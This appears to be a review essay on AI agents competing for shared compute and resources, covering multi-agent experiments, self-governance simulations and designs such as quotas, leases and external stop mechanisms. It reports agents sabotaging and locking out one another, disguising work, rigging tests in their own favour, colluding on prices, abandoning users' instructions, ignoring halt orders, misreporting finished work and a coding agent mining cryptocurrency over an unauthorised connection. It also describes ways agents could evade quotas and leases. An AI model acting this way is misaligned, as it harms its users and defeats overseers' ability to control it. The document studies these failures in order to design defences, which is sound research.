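More restraint survives in small groups because some of them, by chance, contain only cooperative strategies, which rarely happens in a group of 64. Members of these cooperative groups can do well enough that other users copy them, much as restraint can spread among animals when cooperators live together.

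Selfish strategies could take over without any model becoming greedier, because users selected them. Instructions to serve the group didn't guarantee a good result. In common-pool groups of 64 where every strategy came from Gemini and was meant to serve the group, the result was only about 50%. The simulation leaves out communication and reputation, so it is better evidence of the pressure on large anonymous groups than of how a real deployment would turn out.

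### Copies that choose alike

Identical agents can waste a shared resource even when none of them gains from it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. One server could process six jobs a round and the other could process two, so the servers could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds.

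In each of 12 groups, 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saw a report of the previous round's traffic. All 16 chose the larger server, which rejected ten. All ten then tried the smaller server, which rejected eight, so each group had finished only eight jobs after two rounds. The eight rejected agents all went back to the larger server. Without the report, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the groups finished sooner.

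In another test, the larger server had just recovered from a failure, and nine jobs remained. Once agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that a job had succeeded there and that the recovery would last, all nine chose the larger server in each of 24 trials. Each time, six of the nine jobs went through and the smaller server went unused. Greed can't explain this, because an agent that expects the other eight to choose the larger server has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at the smaller one.

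All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left capacity unused. The researchers then gave each agent a number without explaining its purpose. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out and finished more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number.

Agents conformed in other experiments too. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), from Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can score more by betraying the other, but both score more if they cooperate than if they both betray. The agents all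 turned to betrayal at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

The same tendency can overwhelm a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Identical reasoning contributed to the flood, but so did the agents' assigned goal, since each was trying to get its own jobs through. Zheng and colleagues found a milder version already happening on the Harvard cluster, where agents checked on waiting jobs in tight loops. Among the heaviest users, agents sent up to 14 times as many queries per job as humans.

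Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that the effect of mixing different models depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. They ran on old and very small language models, such as GPT-2, which forecast demand from recent attendance figures. In some groups, the agents also adjusted their behaviour after good and bad results.

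When the resource had room for at least four of the seven agents, groups of different models that learned overloaded it least often, and with room for five or six they almost never did. With room for three or fewer, they overloaded it more often than agents that chose by flipping weighted coins. Identical agents that learned did worst when room was scarce, because all seven could move together. Letting agents form factions with others of similar habits reduced overload when room was scarce and slightly increased it when room was plentiful.

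The coin-flippers had an advantage, because Johnson weighted their coins so that average demand exactly matched the capacity. With room for two, agents flipping such coins still exceed the capacity in about 32% of rounds. The paper also finds that some agents "profit" while the system fails, but its scoring counts staying away from an overloaded resource as a win. With room for only one, the most successful agents won 84% of rounds, although too many agents turned up in about 92%, so most of those wins brought the agent nothing from the resource.

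### Conflicting orders and convenient agreements

Anthropic also set three copies of one model to work on the same server. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work.

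The outcome of the conflict varied greatly between models. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older Claude models, one agent shut out the rest or the conflict was still going after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful endings, agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide.

Agents that reached a truce had sometimes behaved badly beforehand. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers honoured the result by abandoning their users' instructions. In one of these contests, the agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

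Agents can also agree at other people's expense. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, and told them to maximise profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls both behaviours collusion, though similar agents might also match prices without any understanding between them.

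Some agents working on shared code avoided conflict in a different way, by dividing it up. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game, and all the games were bad. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents made many clashing changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided clashes mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on common files and still got most of their changes accepted.

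Coordination was easier when agents didn't depend on one another's work. Forty-five Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the code assigned to the separate agents. Within that code, both groups found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token.

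### Cases outside games

The clearest account of an agent diverting compute is in *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's coding agent ROME. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team training ROME suspected an ordinary break-in, but the alerts coincided with moments when the agent was running code. The agent had used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. No one had prompted it to do either, and neither was needed for its tasks.

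Alerts recurred across several training runs, so a single freak event can't explain them all. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. "Instrumental" implies that the mining served some further purpose, but the team doesn't identify one, and it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would help with a coding task. Mining may also have been one of the many actions that training leads a model to try.

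*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) records more ordinary waste. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model memory, email and control of a computer. One researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other's messages, and they did for at least nine days. The researcher also asked an agent to watch a file. It started two programs with no stopping point and said it had finished. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent listed wasted resources among the problems but left both programs running.

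A tester also exhausted an owner's email server by sending about ten messages with 10 MB attachments. The agents had agreed to keep a record of every exchange with the tester and never told the owner about the growing demand for storage.

People provoked these failures on purpose, and some were small. The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, which a single coding agent can use in one session. An earlier loop alarmed an owner into shutting down an agent, but a person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages. The failures Shapira and colleagues document are mostly carelessness about when to stop, with no sign that the agents wanted the resources.

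### Which causes does the evidence support?

Identical reasoning is the explanation with the most direct support. The server experiment changed only how the numbers were distributed within groups, while the success record and the overall mix of numbers stayed the same. Copies with different numbers finished more jobs, so sameness must have caused part of the waste.

Assigned goals also matter. When Willis and colleagues changed only the attitude the instructions asked for, GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies went from taking the modest share in 67% of test situations to taking it in 15%. The agents on the shared server fought because their orders conflicted. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "race for compute" with a similar origin, in which five agents each score higher the more compute they get. Their combined requests can exceed the budget even though a workable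 division exists.

Poor foresight explains much of what happened in GovSim, where models often couldn't work out a sustainable amount to take. It could plausibly explain the drained energy reserves too, but those agents also had no way to make agreements.

Agents do take resources strategically, mostly to achieve a goal they were assigned. Agents disguised their programs to finish a task, fixed prices to maximise profit and chose tests that would favour their own work. None of these experiments shows an agent hoarding compute for a purpose of its own. ROME's mining comes closest, because nobody had assigned it, but it is weak evidence of a strategy because we don't know what the agent would have gained.

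### Do more capable models do better?

More capable models are better at understanding a shared resource and at repairing a conflict. The strongest models of 2024 were the only ones to last a year in GovSim, and Mythos 5 reached truces where older Claude models kept fighting. Anthropic also tested groups of four agents that had to combine scattered facts to make the right decision. Mythos 5 groups succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for other Claude models. Newer models were better at noticing when a source was lying.

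However, the same abilities make agents more effective opponents. Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out tasks doesn't make agents cooperative. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* suggests this could be because stronger models may set aside their assigned roles to pursue reward.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), a companion to Johnson's study, tested large commercial models in a similar game over 43 runs. Johnson reports that more capable models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than smaller ones. The game rewards doing what others don't, so an agent gains nothing by working out the best choice if every other agent reasons the same way.

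Many of the 2026 results, including those on energy reserves and on groups of hundreds, come from small models set to reason briefly. Stronger models might do better in the same tests. But the server experiment included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with more time to reason, and groups of both still left capacity unused.

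## What happened when artificial agents were given rules, sanctions and votes?

The agents that emptied GovSim's lake could talk about restraint, but they had no way to enforce it. Other experiments have let software agents expel members, fine them or pass binding laws. Binding rules often made a shared resource last longer, provided the resource could support everyone. Punishment was less reliable, because it sometimes caused greater losses than it prevented and some agents used it to get rid of rivals.

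### Ostrom's principles as a program

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) translated the first six of Ostrom's eight principles into formal logic. They left nested organisation for later, and their simulation contained no outside authority that could threaten the group's right to organise.

The translation separates what an agent can physically do from what it has the power to do and what it may do. Any agent can take from the pool, but a request counts only if the agent is a member, hasn't already made one in that round and isn't under a sanction. An agent in the role of head must then allocate resources by whichever method is in force. If a member takes more than its allocation and a monitor reports it, the member's offence count rises by one, and the head can impose the matching sanction. When expulsion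 is left to the gatekeeper's discretion, the gatekeeper has the power to expel any member but may do so only if that member's sanctions have reached a set level.

Pitt and colleagues tested the rules by rewriting them in an ordinary programming language and simulating 120 agents, 100 of them members. The pool held up to 10,000 units and refilled at a rate that changed every 50 rounds. Together, the members wanted about 4,500 units a round. In some tests, half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation, and others took the wrong amount by accident. Under graduated sanctions, a member could not request resources for five rounds after a first offence, ten after a second and 15 after a third. A fourth offence led to expulsion. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, for up to 500 rounds per run.

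| Members | Principles in force | What happened | Resources used by agents, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obey | Boundaries | All pools ran out after about 140 rounds | 30% |
| All obey | Boundaries and allocation rules | A fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long | 39% |
| All obey | The same, plus voting | All pools lasted 500 rounds | Almost 100% |
| Half cheat, some err | The same three | Four-fifths ran out before round 140, the rest soon after round 300 | 38% |
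| Half cheat, some err | Plus monitoring, with expulsion for a first offence | Very few pools ran out, but well over half the members were expelled | 50% |
| Half cheat, some err | Plus graduated sanctions | No pool ran out, and many more members stayed | 77% |
| Half cheat, some err | Plus appeals | Very few pools ran out, and still more members stayed | 79% |

Voting made the largest difference, but probably because it let the group respond quickly to changes in the pool. Each round, members voted to serve requests in order if the pool was well stocked and to ration it otherwise. In the runs without voting, an outside authority made the same choice on the same basis, but only once every 50 rounds. An administrator that checked the pool every round might have done just as well.

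The success of graduated sanctions also depends on the assumption that cheaters could become more obedient after serving a sanction, which made it sensible to keep them in the group. No cheaters in the simulation responded to sanctions by hiding their use.

Monitoring had to match the amount of cheating. Each check on a member used 50 units from the pool, so checking 10% of members used 500 units a round, about a ninth of what the members wanted. When every member obeyed, that monitoring was enough to empty all 100 pools before round 150. The same monitoring saved 70 of the 100 pools when half the members cheated, while checking only 1% of members saved none.

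Pitt and colleagues conclude that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution. This conclusion is too strong, because their obedient groups lasted without monitoring, sanctions or appeals.

### Agents that learned to remove their rivals

Later experimenters let agents learn by trial and error. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues put 12 agents on a map where they collected apples. Each agent learned separately and was rewarded only for the apples it collected. Apples grew back faster where more remained. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby had a 10% chance of growing a new one at each step, a spot with one or two had a 1% chance, and a spot with none stayed empty. Agents could also fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. Firing earned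 no reward and used up time.

At first, the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games, they had become good enough at harvesting to strip the map of apples. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

From about the 1,500th game, the harvest recovered because the agents learned to use the beam. When apples were scarce, an agent that removed a rival with the beam had more left for itself, and agents gradually began to do this when apples were plentiful too. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. In a version without the beam, agents often used up the apples before the game ended.

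The agents learned to attack because it benefited them directly, and they could attack others whether or not those agents had taken too much. When only one of the 12 agents had the beam, it defended a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, who depleted the rest of the map. Frank's equation for policing leaves out this risk. On maps where walls gave each territory a single entrance, the first agent to learn to defend a territory could take most of the apples for a long time.

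Every agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group would have collected the most if seven agents had refrained.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained to forage for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect later, so agents struggled to learn which berry had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when other agents punished anyone who ate them.

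The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry, and the agents' overall returns improved further. The pointless rule helped them learn to enforce and obey rules in general, which made them better at enforcing the useful one. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), found that this benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning.

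### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

Language models start with some knowledge of rules and punishment, because their training data is full of writing about both. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members.

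If all seven agents were in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed. Agents also had 20 tokens for a second stage, in which members of the group with sanctions could spend 1 token to give another member 1 or take away 3. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. Agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't build a reputation.

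The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
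| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | Close to 0% in the final rounds | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
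| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

Contributions by o1-mini eventually fell to zero. One o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions reasoned that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. That is correct, but the instructions never told agents to maximise their own payoff. The models may therefore have behaved differently partly because they assumed the game had different goals.

The results are weak evidence that reasoning itself causes free riding. Most of the comparisons are between models that also differ in many other ways. The one model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, o3-mini, contributed more on average as its effort increased, though it also had the most free riders at the highest level. The highest effort level and o1-preview had only one run each, while the others had five.

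Sanctions also probably don't explain why some groups cooperated. GPT-4o agents almost never punished anyone, and none of them was a free rider. People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. A reward moved one token from one member to another, so the group's total earnings stayed the same. Each punishment destroyed four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

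When agents did punish, the punishment could cancel the gains from cooperation. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini's contributions would have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens a round if nobody had punished. The agents earned 37, less than if they had all contributed nothing. Punishment also left GPT-4o-mini earning less than three of the five reasoning entries, although it contributed more than any of them. In the 1992 experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, people who could fine one another but not talk wasted their gains in a similar way.

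### Voting and imitation

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, separated the effect of voting from that of copying successful peers. They had agents share a fishery without giving them the formula that linked their choices to their results, because a model that recognises the payoffs might repeat a strategy from its training data instead of working one out.

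Each round, agents chose how hard to fish, consumed a fixed amount and could punish another agent at a loss to themselves. They also saw how some of the others had done, proposed a rule in ordinary language and voted on the proposals. The winning rule was not enforced automatically, so agents judged for themselves whether others had complied. A run ended when the fish ran out, when any agent starved or after 50 rounds.

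The researchers then removed voting, information about peers' success, or both. They tested these changes on DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with ten runs of each combination of conditions.

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither voting nor information about peers' success | 16.2 |
| Information about peers' success only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Voting only, in groups that began with selfish attitudes | 38.2 |

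Voting worked better than imitation, possibly because the successful peer an agent copies may be overfishing. Selfish strategies spread similarly among the simulated users in Willis and colleagues' study. But voting alone did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

Agents could punish in all of these versions, so the comparison can't show how much punishment contributed. Gupta and colleagues removed punishment after 15 rounds in groups of ten simple programmed agents, and the resource then ran down faster.

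In the main experiment, which used seven models, a group's starting attitude often mattered less than the model it ran on. When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often lasted all 50 rounds, while survival times for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups levelled off at about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so reasoning doesn't always undermine cooperation. Some groups of smaller models that started out altruistic caught so little that agents starved.

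### Laws written by the agents

In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote laws as computer programs. The experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, put five agents in charge of a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round. An agent that caught less had to draw on its savings, and if those ran out, it starved and left the game.

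After fishing, the agents talked and could each propose a law. The system tested each law on a copy of the game and gave its proposer up to two chances to fix errors. Voters then saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, fine an agent by taking back some or all of its excess catch, move savings between agents, build up a common treasury or exile members.

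Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, running each one five times in every condition. In the comparison groups, agents could talk but not pass laws.

| Lake | Sustainable catch by the end (five agents need 35) | Runs completed without starvation, no laws | Runs completed without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
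| Capacity falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Capacity falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

When fish were abundant, laws raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 of 40 runs to 30 of 40. This is promising but uncertain, because if laws made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, or about 21% after correcting for the study's six comparisons. The effect varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, but Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one. A run in which the group exiled one of its five agents still counted as a success if nobody starved.

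The advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed everyone. At a capacity of 56, the sustainable catch was exactly enough for four of the five agents, so four could have survived if the group had kept the lake full and exiled one member early. Agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it, as these figures from all three lakes show.

| Type of law | Share of 2,171 proposals | Share of those that passed |
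|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named in the list of effects | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile that would take effect later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Many proposed exile laws would have removed more agents than seemed arithmetically necessary. In the harshest lake, 118 proposals named the agents to be exiled, and 91 of those would have removed at least two. Agents facing removal voted yes only 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed voted yes 18% of the time.

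Rehm tried three changes in this lake. Letting the models reason at length raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups survived by reducing their membership. Starting with 100 units in the treasury produced the same rate, but ten of the 11 groups that succeeded this way kept all five members. The treasury could have covered a shortfall of 7 units in each of the 12 rounds, but agents still had to pass a law to distribute the units, and most groups failed. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the rate from 2.5% to only 15%, a difference that could be due to chance.

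### How the ballot changed the vote

Rehm found that presentation had a large effect on approval for exile, though the low approval could still reflect a reluctance to harm another agent. He took one law from an earlier run and changed only when the exile would happen and whether the ballot showed the victim. When the exile was immediate and the ballot named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour, compared with 55% when the exile would happen in a later round and the ballot showed no victim.

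Most voters understood the deferred law, and two-thirds mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. Showing them the law's full code lowered approval of both versions but didn't close the gap between them. In a follow-up, an immediate exile that didn't name the victim won only 15% of votes, so timing mattered more than anonymity.

Adding a sentence to the ballot could affect votes even more. In the harshest conditions, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. That rate rose to 91% when the ballot mentioned a duty to the community and fell to 2.5% when it included an instruction to act in their own interest. Across all conditions, telling voters that an exiled agent would not survive lowered approval for removing another agent by 10 percentage points, while telling them that exile required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28 points.

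### How much can a simulated commons show?

Penalties work far better in these games than in a village. The monitor in Pitt and colleagues' simulation never misreports what an agent took. Agents in the two-group game see exactly what everyone contributed, and GovSim-SelfGovern counts every fish and collects every fine. No agent can hide its catch, refuse to pay or return under a new name after exile. The farmers of Valencia employed ditch-riders and held a weekly court to deal with such evasion. The games are therefore better at testing which rules agents choose than whether those rules would stop a determined cheater.

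The stakes are also simulated, since an exiled agent loses only its place in a game, while people in laboratory experiments go home with less money when they lose tokens. An agent's vote may depend on the role its instructions suggest, which would explain how one added sentence could change the vote so much. If so, an agent's behaviour in such a game is a poor guide to what it would do under different instructions.

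Language models may also recognise these games and know how they are expected to end. Public goods games are standard in economics, and the agents that stopped contributing in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment often justified it with ideas from game theory. The patterns stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the game's numbers and retold it as a story for two of the models. The results therefore don't depend on one exact wording, but a model could recognise the game in either form. Hiding the payoffs, as Gupta and colleagues did, makes it harder for a model to recall a ready-made answer, although a fishery that everyone might overfish is still a familiar example. A shared resource that agents encounter during ordinary work, like Anthropic's overloaded job queue, is a better test.

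In the two studies that report most fully on sanctions and laws, every group had five or seven copies of one model. Neither study included an agent told to exploit the others, although a single greedy newcomer did serious damage in the original GovSim. The models were also weaker than the best of late 2026, and it is hard to predict how stronger ones would behave. Rehm's test of longer reasoning is more informative on this than comparing different models, because it changed only one setting on the same models. Longer reasoning helped, but the groups that survived did so by shedding members, and most groups still failed.

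## Do limits set in advance carry over to AI agents sharing compute?

A honeybee larva in a worker cell gets too little food to become a queen, so workers never have to catch one trying. One advantage of a limit like this for AI agents is that it works even on an agent that hides its plans. But each limit found in nature depends on particular conditions, and a shared computer doesn't always meet them.

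### Food control and quotas

Food control works in honeybees because larvae depend entirely on the workers for food. Compute is at least as essential to an agent, which can't plan or run anything without it, so a quota can hold an agent back if another program controls the supply. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway outside the agent that checks a token quota before each call to a model, using an estimate of all the tokens the call will need, and records the actual number afterwards. Running a tool doesn't necessarily use tokens, so separate limits cover how often tools run, how long they take and how much text they return. An isolated partition goes further by giving an agent its own fixed part of the machine, so it can't slow down the others even if it uses all of that part.

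A limit on the whole group doesn't have the same effect. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a team of agents sharing a pool of credits for model calls that refills daily. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool runs out early and every task stalls, including those that used little. They doubt that voluntary restraint can solve this when several organisations share a resource, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. They suggest that the shared system enforce prices, quotas or rationing. They also suggest automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high, with secret thresholds so that agents can't game them. A quota doesn't need to be secret, because knowing the limit doesn't help an agent exceed it.

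A capable agent might instead look for compute elsewhere. If it has run out of tokens, it could ask a second agent with tokens left to do the work. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because the second agent misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it, since developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They propose narrowing an agent's permissions each time it passes work on and checking them again before every sensitive action. A partition also has to close off the network. ROME, the coding agent that mined cryptocurrency, had opened a connection to an outside machine.

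### Leases and programmed cell death

A lease ends unless somebody renews it, much as many cells die without survival signals. If an agent starts a job on ten graphics processors (GPUs) and forgets about it over a 48-hour weekend, the job wastes 480 GPU-hours. Under a one-hour lease that nobody renews, it wastes at most 10.

Shorter leases waste less compute, but they stop useful work by accident more often. The last column below assumes that one renewal in 1,000 fails.

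| Length of lease | Most a forgotten job can waste | Renewals a useful 48-hour job needs | Chance that the useful job loses its lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lease | 480 GPU-hours | 0 | 0% |
| 24 hours | 240 GPU-hours | 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 hours | 40 GPU-hours | 11 | 1.1% |
| 1 hour | 10 GPU-hours | 47 | 4.6% |
| 5 minutes | 0.8 GPU-hours | 575 | 44% |

Trying again before the lease runs out removes most of this risk, unless the same fault blocks both attempts.

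Since 2002, a research project called apoptotic computing has tried to build this kind of cell death into software. It distinguishes programs that stop when they receive a self-destruct signal from programs that stop by default unless they keep receiving a "stay alive" signal. Stopping by default is safer, because a self-destruct signal might never arrive and an adaptive program could learn to ignore it. But an attacker who blocks the "stay alive" signals can shut down healthy programs.

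Experiments with AI agents support the case for stopping by default. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, found that asking agents to limit their own use of a server had no measurable effect. In another test, agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were ordered to halt partway through a routine server check, and none stopped in 40 trials. When the order arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials and carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. A program outside the model that ended the run when the order appeared worked in all 120 trials, across six models. Most of these models are old and newer ones may comply more often, but an operator needs a stop that works whichever model is running. A lease also works without an order having to arrive.

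Agent software often lets the model decide when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys what ends a run in 17 widely used agent frameworks. In OpenAI's framework, a run ends when the model writes an answer of the right type without calling a tool. MetaGPT runs an agent until it "thinks it is time to stop", but also caps the number of rounds. Such caps may not cover programs an agent leaves running afterwards. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, one agent set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for another agent's messages.

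Renewal has to depend on something that a useless job can't provide. Some cancer cells survive by making their own growth signals, and an agent could similarly run a script that renews its lease every hour. Before the main experiment in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), the researchers found that files meant to show that an agent was alive could still indicate activity after it had frozen or died. They measured the growth of its transcript instead, though an agent stuck in a loop would pass that test too. For jobs that use a lot of compute, requiring the owner's approval or evidence of useful results would be safer.

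The same experiment shows that a generous time limit may never take effect. Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 5 had at least 168 hours each, and none reached its deadline. Twelve stopped because they reached their spending limit and four because they filed a final report.

Leases are particularly useful for sub-agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that sub-agents can outlive the agent that started them while pursuing goals of their own. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down its sub-agents, and that every agent have a limited lifespan in case the shutdown signal doesn't reach it.

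An agent that stops midway can lose hours of work, whereas a body loses little when one cell dies. Short leases are therefore more practical if agents can save their work. *Quine* (2026), a system that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, lets an agent save its progress and restart with a clean memory while continuing the same task.

A capable agent could disable a stopping mechanism inside its own software, much as a cancer cell loses *TP53*, so the scheduler has to time the lease and withdraw the processors itself. But a lease can't stop an agent that has copied itself to a machine the scheduler doesn't control. Reid and colleagues call this rogue replication and put it at the limit of what an organisation deploying agents can prevent.

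### Random allocation and fair meiosis

Meiosis is fair because neither copy of a chromosome can change its odds and there are only two copies in the draw. A lottery scheduler can easily meet the first condition by drawing the numbers itself, so that an agent gains nothing by planning, pleading or exaggerating.

Random assignment also prevents identical agents from all making the same choice. In the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, for example, a scheduler could have kept both servers fully used by sending six randomly chosen jobs to the larger one and two to the smaller one in each round. If agents divide a project into parts, assigning the parts at random removes any reason to make one part easy, as it did with the stacks of timber in Törbel.

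Some genes get around fair meiosis by killing the eggs or sperm that lack them. Agents can similarly shut down one another's programs, as the copies on Anthropic's server did. If ten agents have one ticket each and one of them shuts down five rivals, its share rises from 10% to 20%. Preventing agents from touching one another's jobs blocks this strategy, but an agent can still collect extra tickets by posing as several agents.

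A lottery is fairest when the prizes are small and frequent. If four agents have equal chances in a weekly lottery for a whole cluster, each has a 32% chance of getting nothing in four weeks. A rota would be fairer, but neither method accounts for whose work is urgent.

### Copies of a model are not like clonal cells

The cells of a body share an interest because they are clones and most can pass on their genes only through the body's eggs or sperm. Copies of an AI model are just as alike, since they share all their weights (the numbers learned in training), but this doesn't give them a common interest, because much of what an agent tries to achieve comes from its instructions. In *Quine*, each new sub-agent gets its own mission. The three copies that fought over Anthropic's server had conflicting instructions.

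In the pool of ten, a member has a reason to hold back only if it values the others' results at more than about 44% of its own. Relatedness determines how much relatives value each other's results, while for agents this depends on training and instructions. The figure could be zero for two copies of one model that work for rivals, or 100% for two different models that work towards the same result.

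Copying a model from one file has one of the benefits of growing a body from one cell. A new copy starts without the habits and mistakes that earlier copies picked up during their work, just as a baby doesn't inherit mutations from its parents' skin.

Shared files can undo this benefit by spreading mistakes from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Over four days, four agents each wasted more than eight hours searching for it.

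AI agents lack the main effect of the single-cell stage, which is that a body made up of selfish cells leaves fewer offspring. A team of agents that wastes a cluster's compute doesn't leave fewer copies of its model, because its owner can start the same model with the same instructions the next day.

### Rewarding only the group's results

To reproduce that effect, developers would have to give every agent in a team the same model, instructions and tools. They would then judge only the team's results and reuse the designs of the most successful teams. An agent designed to take too much compute would share it only with agents of the same design, so it could never take advantage of agents that use less.

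A simpler approach is to reward every member of a team equally for what the team achieves. In the pool of ten, taking an extra unit lowers the group's total by 1. If the members share that total equally, the taker loses 0.1 like everyone else and has no reason to take the unit.

Equal rewards remove the incentive to take too much, but they also invite free riding. Suppose each of ten agents can do work worth 1 to the team, split equally, by spending 0.3 from its own budget. If all ten work, each ends up with 0.7. If one stops working while the other nine continue, it ends up with 0.9 and the others with 0.6.

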